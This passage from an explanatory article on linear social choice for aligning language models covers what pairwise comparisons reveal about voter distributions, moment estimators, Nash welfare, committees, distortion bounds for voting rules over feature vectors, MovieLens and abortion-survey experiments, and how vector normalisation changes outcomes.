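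These figures assume that voters never make mistakes. The paper extends its method to random errors, but these can greatly increase the number of voters needed. For example, if voters follow the Bradley–Terry model and both their vectors and the difference vectors have length 1, most answers are close to coin flips, and the same accuracy takes about 2,000 times as many voters.

A Bradley–Terry fit to uniformly distributed comparisons already points in the direction of $\bar\theta$. So with ideal data, the new estimator adds little to ordinary practice for a developer who only wants to maximise average utility. The paper is more useful for showing which other goals can't be met with such data.

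### Opposite voters cancel out

Suppose half of population A is at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), while half of population B is at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1). Apart from ties, every comparison splits each population in half, so if each person answers only one, the developer can't tell which population is answering, however many people respond. But a candidate at (1, 0) gives half of A a utility of 1 and the other half −1, while everyone in B gets 0.

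Asking each voter about two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), settles it:

| Voter | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (1, 0) | yes | yes |
| A, at (−1, 0) | no | no |
| B, at (0, 1) | yes | no |
| B, at (0, −1) | no | yes |

Voters in A give the same answer twice and voters in B don't. The developer needs to know only that two answers came from one person, not who that person is.

PO and PMC can't distinguish the two populations either, because both axioms depend only on the share of voters who prefer each direction. The same is true of every rule that uses only pairwise vote counts, including LCPO, the Borda count and a Bradley–Terry fit.

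The paper's analysis implies that single comparisons reveal exactly how many more voters there are at each θ than at −θ. The only information lost is about pairs of opposite voters, who cancel out. If no voter has an opposite, for instance because there is a direction that every voter likes, unlimited single comparisons identify the whole distribution, although recovering it from a realistic sample may be very hard.

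### Richer answers

To estimate $M_2$ from two comparisons per voter, the developer averages the matrix $q_1q_2^{\top}$ over all voters, counting zero for anyone who didn't say yes to both, and divides by $c_d^2$. The same method with k comparisons per voter gives the kth moment.

Two comparisons per voter identify every moment, and hence the whole distribution. One answer per voter already determines the average of any product of an odd number of θ's coordinates, because such a product changes sign between θ and −θ. A product of an even number of coordinates can be split into two factors that each have an odd number, and the developer can estimate one factor from each of the voter's two answers.

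| Answers per voter | What they identify | Voters needed for an error of ε, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | the average voter and other odd moments | $d/\varepsilon^2$ for the average voter |
| Two comparisons | the whole distribution | $d/\varepsilon^2$ for the second moment, $k(d+1)^{3k+2}/\varepsilon^2$ for the kth |
| k comparisons | the first k moments by the direct method | $k(2\pi)^k d^{\lceil k/2\rceil}/\varepsilon^2$ for the kth |
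| One graded comparison | the whole distribution, for almost every threshold | no known bound |

Estimating the second moment takes at most on the order of d voters, even though it has about d²/2 separate entries. For higher moments, two comparisons per voter stop being practical. With 768 features, the bound for the third moment exceeds $10^{31}$ voters, ignoring constant factors. This is only an upper bound, so a better estimator might need far fewer.

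In a graded comparison, the voter says whether they *strongly* prefer one response, meaning that ⟨θ, q⟩ is at least some threshold τ. Opposite voters no longer cancel out. With q = (1, 0) and τ = 0.5, half of population A reports a strong preference and nobody in B does. But every voter must use the same threshold, and the developer must know the length of q. The threshold must also suit the number of features. With 768 features and random directions of length 1, ⟨θ, q⟩ is typically about 0.036, so practically nobody would report a strong preference at τ = 0.5.

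All these estimators draw q uniformly from the sphere. The paper leaves open how much a developer can learn when, as is usual, the available responses don't cover every direction.

### Choosing one winner or several

With the first two moments, a developer can choose the candidate that maximizes average utility minus α times the standard deviation of utilities. A larger α puts more weight on equality. The guaranteed error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of voters, so halving it takes 16 times as many voters.

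This objective can violate PO. Suppose the voters are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the candidates are a = (1, 3) and b = (0.9, 0.9). Both voters prefer a, which has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. But with α = 2, a scores 0 and b scores 0.9. The penalty can lower a candidate's score because one voter gains more than another, even when no voter is worse off.

Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, also favours equality but never overrules a unanimous preference. It makes sense only if the candidate gives every voter positive utility. The developer can approximate the logarithm by a polynomial, whose average depends only on the moments. If the highest utility is at most s² times the lowest, k moments determine Nash welfare to within

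$$\frac{(s-1)^{k+1}}{(k+1)\,(s+1)^{k}}.$$

If the highest utility is nine times the lowest, s is 3 and this is 0.17 with two moments and 0.025 with four. These correspond to errors of about 18 and 2.5 per cent in the geometric mean of utilities. If a candidate gives everyone positive utility, no two voters are opposites, so single comparisons are in principle enough for this objective, although according to the paper they can't generally support it.

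A developer may also want to offer a committee of several responses and let each user take their favourite. The paper measures a committee by the average utility voters get from their favourite member. The committee {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} gives everyone in population A a utility of 1 and everyone in B a utility of 0, while {(0, 1), (0, −1)} does the reverse. So with single comparisons, a developer could easily choose the committee that gives every user a utility of 0.

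The paper proves that 2Bd/ε moments, up to a constant factor, are enough to come within ε of the best committee. With d = 768 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 15,000 moments. The result shows that moments contain the necessary information, but it doesn't give a usable method.

### The cost of seeing only rankings

Even complete rankings don't record how much voters care. Distortion measures the damage. If W(c) is the sum of all voters' utilities for candidate c, the distortion of a rule f is

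$$D(f)=\max_{\text{ballots}}\ \max_{\text{utilities that fit them}}\ \frac{\max_c W(c)}{\mathbb{E}[W(f)]}.$$

The definition uses an expectation because some rules choose at random. A distortion of 1 means the rule always chooses the best candidate, and a distortion of 3 means the best candidate can have three times the welfare of the rule's choice.

Suppose there are candidates at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each voter's two weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Of 100 voters, 51 prefer the first candidate. Those 51 might be almost indifferent, with weights near (0.5, 0.5), while the other 49 have weights of (0, 1). The first candidate then has a welfare of about 25.5 and the second about 74.5, a ratio of 2.9. Choosing the second candidate has a slightly higher worst-case ratio of 3.1. A coin flip always has an expected welfare of 50, and neither candidate's welfare can exceed 75.5, so the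 coin flip's worst-case ratio is 1.5.

One comparison per voter was enough to maximise welfare in the earlier result, where the developer can ask about any direction. Complete rankings lose so much welfare here because a ballot covers only the listed candidates. In this election, asking voters to compare (1, 0) with (0, 2) would show who values the first feature more than twice as much as the second, which we can't learn from their ranking of the original two candidates.

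### Bounds that depend on the number of features

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik require all voter and candidate vectors to have non-negative entries that sum to 1. They also assume that every voter's vector is a weighted average of the candidates' vectors, so that no voter is indifferent to every candidate. Without some limit on vector lengths, distortion is unbounded, because one voter with a very long vector could outweigh everyone else.

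In the classical version of this problem, features play no role and each voter's utilities for the m candidates sum to 1. The best possible distortion then grows as m² for deterministic rules and as √m for randomised ones. Such bounds are useless for language models, which can write a practically unlimited number of responses. The linear model replaces m with d:

| Rule | Uses candidates' features? | Distortion |
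|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | of the order of d times the smaller of m and n |
| Maximum coordinate plurality | yes | at most of the order of d³ |
| Any deterministic rule | yes or no | at least of the order of d² |
| Random dictatorship | no | between the orders of d and d³ |
| Pure stable lottery | no | at most of the order of d |
| Linear stable lottery | yes | at most 2√d |
| Any randomised rule | yes or no | at least of the order of √d |

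The lower bounds come from the classical problem, the special case with one candidate on each axis. In this case, a deterministic winner may be the favourite of only a fraction 1/d of the voters, and those voters may be nearly indifferent between the candidates and give the winner a utility of just 1/d.

Maximum coordinate plurality picks a finalist for each feature, the candidate with the most of it, and then holds a plurality vote among the finalists. Every voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d. Because the voter is an average of candidates, some finalist also has at least 1/d of that feature, and so gives the voter a utility of at least 1/d². There are at most d finalists, so the winner has at least n/d supporters and a welfare of at least n/d³, while no candidate's welfare can exceed n.

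The linear stable lottery uses one of two procedures, chosen by a coin toss. The first picks a candidate at random without using the votes, with probabilities set so that every voter's expected utility is at least 1/d. The second draws a committee of √d candidates from a stable lottery and then picks one of its members. In a stable lottery, for any candidate outside the committee, at most n/√d voters on average prefer that candidate to every committee member.

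Let c\* be the best candidate. Every voter who doesn't prefer c\* to the whole committee gets at least as much from some member as from c\*, and each of the other voters loses at most 1. So the expected total welfare of the members is at least W(c\*) − n/√d. The first procedure yields at least n/d, and √d times this amount covers the missing n/√d. Together, these bounds give the factor of 2√d.

This is the best possible growth rate, but the guarantee is weak. With 10 features, it allows the best candidate to have about 6 times the welfare of the rule's choice, and with 768 features, about 55 times. For the same numbers of features, the d³ bound allows factors of 1,000 and about 450 million. Nobody knows whether a deterministic rule without access to the features can have any bound that depends only on d.

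The linear model also handles duplicates sensibly, because a copy of an existing candidate doesn't change what utilities the voters could have. The harmonic rule, a randomised rule that works well in the classical setting, can do badly when there are many duplicates. It gives the candidate in ith place on a ballot a score of 1/i plus a small constant, then picks a candidate with probability proportional to total score. If all voters are at (1, 0), with one candidate there and 999 identical candidates at (0, 1), the rule picks the candidate they all prefer only about 7 per cent of the time.

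### The best rule for a given set of ballots

Worst cases may be rare, so Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik also compute the choice with the lowest distortion for the ballots at hand. Each ballot limits its voter's vector to a region with flat sides, and together these regions determine where the average of the voters' vectors could lie. For any two candidates, a linear program tests whether the first could have more than a given multiple of the second's welfare. Repeating the test with different multiples finds the worst ratio, and the deterministic version picks the candidate whose worst ratio is lowest.

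The randomised version searches over lotteries. It starts with a few possible average voters and finds the best lottery against them, then looks for another average voter for whom that lottery does worse than for any of these. It adds this voter and repeats until it finds no more. Both versions can be computed in polynomial time and also work with incomplete rankings. Each does at least as well as any other rule of its kind on every set of ballots, so the best bounds in the table also apply to it, up to a small numerical tolerance.

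The researchers tested the rules on film ratings and opinions about abortion. The film data, MovieLens 100K, has 100,000 ratings of about 1,700 films by about 1,000 users. They fitted non-negative vectors to the ratings and, for each number of features, drew 20 random elections with 100 voters and 25 films. In the abortion survey, 100 people rated five statements. The researchers got the statements' vectors by applying principal component analysis to a language model's embeddings.

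The instance-optimal rules had the lowest worst-case distortion on both datasets, and their advantage seemed to grow with the number of features. Even plurality did surprisingly well when measured against the fitted utilities instead of the worst-case ones. The instance-optimal rules took much longer to compute, especially with more candidates.

Worst-case distortion fell as the number of features rose, although the theoretical lower bounds rise. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik conclude that using rankings instead of utilities matters less in practice when there are more features. But the set-up may partly explain the fall. The number of films stayed at 25, and vectors that spread a total of 1 over more features can easily become more alike, which would bring all the welfare ratios closer to 1. The film utilities were also linear by construction, and five statements are weak evidence about embeddings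 with hundreds of dimensions.

### Low distortion and the axioms

A rule with low distortion can still violate PO. For example, with four features, one candidate on each axis, and voters who all rank the first candidate first, the linear stable lottery uses committees of two. It picks someone other than the unanimous favourite at least half the time when it uses the committee and three quarters of the time when it ignores the votes, or at least 62.5 per cent of the time overall.

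Maximum coordinate plurality can fail without any randomness. Suppose every voter is at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1):

| Candidate | Utility for every voter | Finalist? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | yes |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.35 | yes |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.20 | yes |
| (0.55, 0.4, 0.05) | 0.44 | no |

The first candidate wins, although everyone prefers the fourth.

These failures are easy to repair. Whenever a rule would pick a candidate that every voter likes less than another, it can pick the other one instead. That raises welfare under all utilities that fit the ballots, so it can't increase distortion.

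No such repair is possible for PMC. In the next election, each candidate again sits on its own axis, so the voters' weights are also their utilities:

| Voter | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.986 | 0.98 | 0.974 | 0.06 |

Every voter ranks a second, so a beats each rival by two votes to one. The majority ranking, a ≻ $c_1$ ≻ $c_2$ ≻ $c_3$, is feasible, so PMC requires a to win, even though a has only about one sixteenth of the welfare of $c_1$. Shrinking everyone's utility for the last three places on their ballot leaves the ballots unchanged and can make the ratio of $c_1$'s welfare to a's arbitrarily large. With four or more features, every rule that satisfies PMC, including LCPO, linear Kemeny and the majority-based loss, therefore has unbounded distortion.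 On these ballots, the highest welfare of any candidate is never more than 5 times that of $c_1$.

The choice between the two standards is less obvious than it looks from the numbers, because the same ballots also fit voters who like *a* almost as much as their favourite, which would make *a* the best candidate by a wide margin. A low-distortion rule avoids *a* because voters might like it much less than that. A developer with some evidence about how strongly people feel should therefore use it instead of guarding against the worst case. The mean-voter theorem describes one favourable case, in which the average voter agrees with every majority above about 63 per cent.

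### Fixing the scale

PO and PMC don't depend on the lengths of voters' vectors, but total welfare does, so both papers have to choose a scale. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* gives every vector a Euclidean length of 1, while the main distortion results scale each vector so that its entries sum to 1.

The choice of how to scale voters' vectors can reverse a decision. Suppose one voter points along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), and a proposed change has the difference vector (2, −5). If each voter's entries sum to 1, the average voter is (0.75, 0.25) and gains 0.25 from the change. If each voter's vector has length 1, the average is about (0.85, 0.35) and loses 0.06. Scaling to length 1 also changes the known lower and upper bounds, which become $d^{3/2}$ and d² for deterministic rules and $d^{1/4}$ and √d for randomised ones.

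Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero utility lies, and a reward model's scores have no natural zero. For example, utilities of 1 and 3 differ by a factor of 3, but adding 10 to both reduces the factor to about 1.2.

Rescaling the candidates is even riskier, because it can change the ballots. A voter at (0.6, 0.4) prefers a response at (2, 2) to one at (3, 0), with utilities of 2.0 and 1.8. Once each response's entries are rescaled to sum to 1, the utilities become 0.5 and 0.6, and the preference is reversed. A developer who normalises embeddings to fit the distortion model should therefore collect or recompute the rankings afterwards. Otherwise, the guarantee will apply to voters whose preferences differ from those in the rankings.
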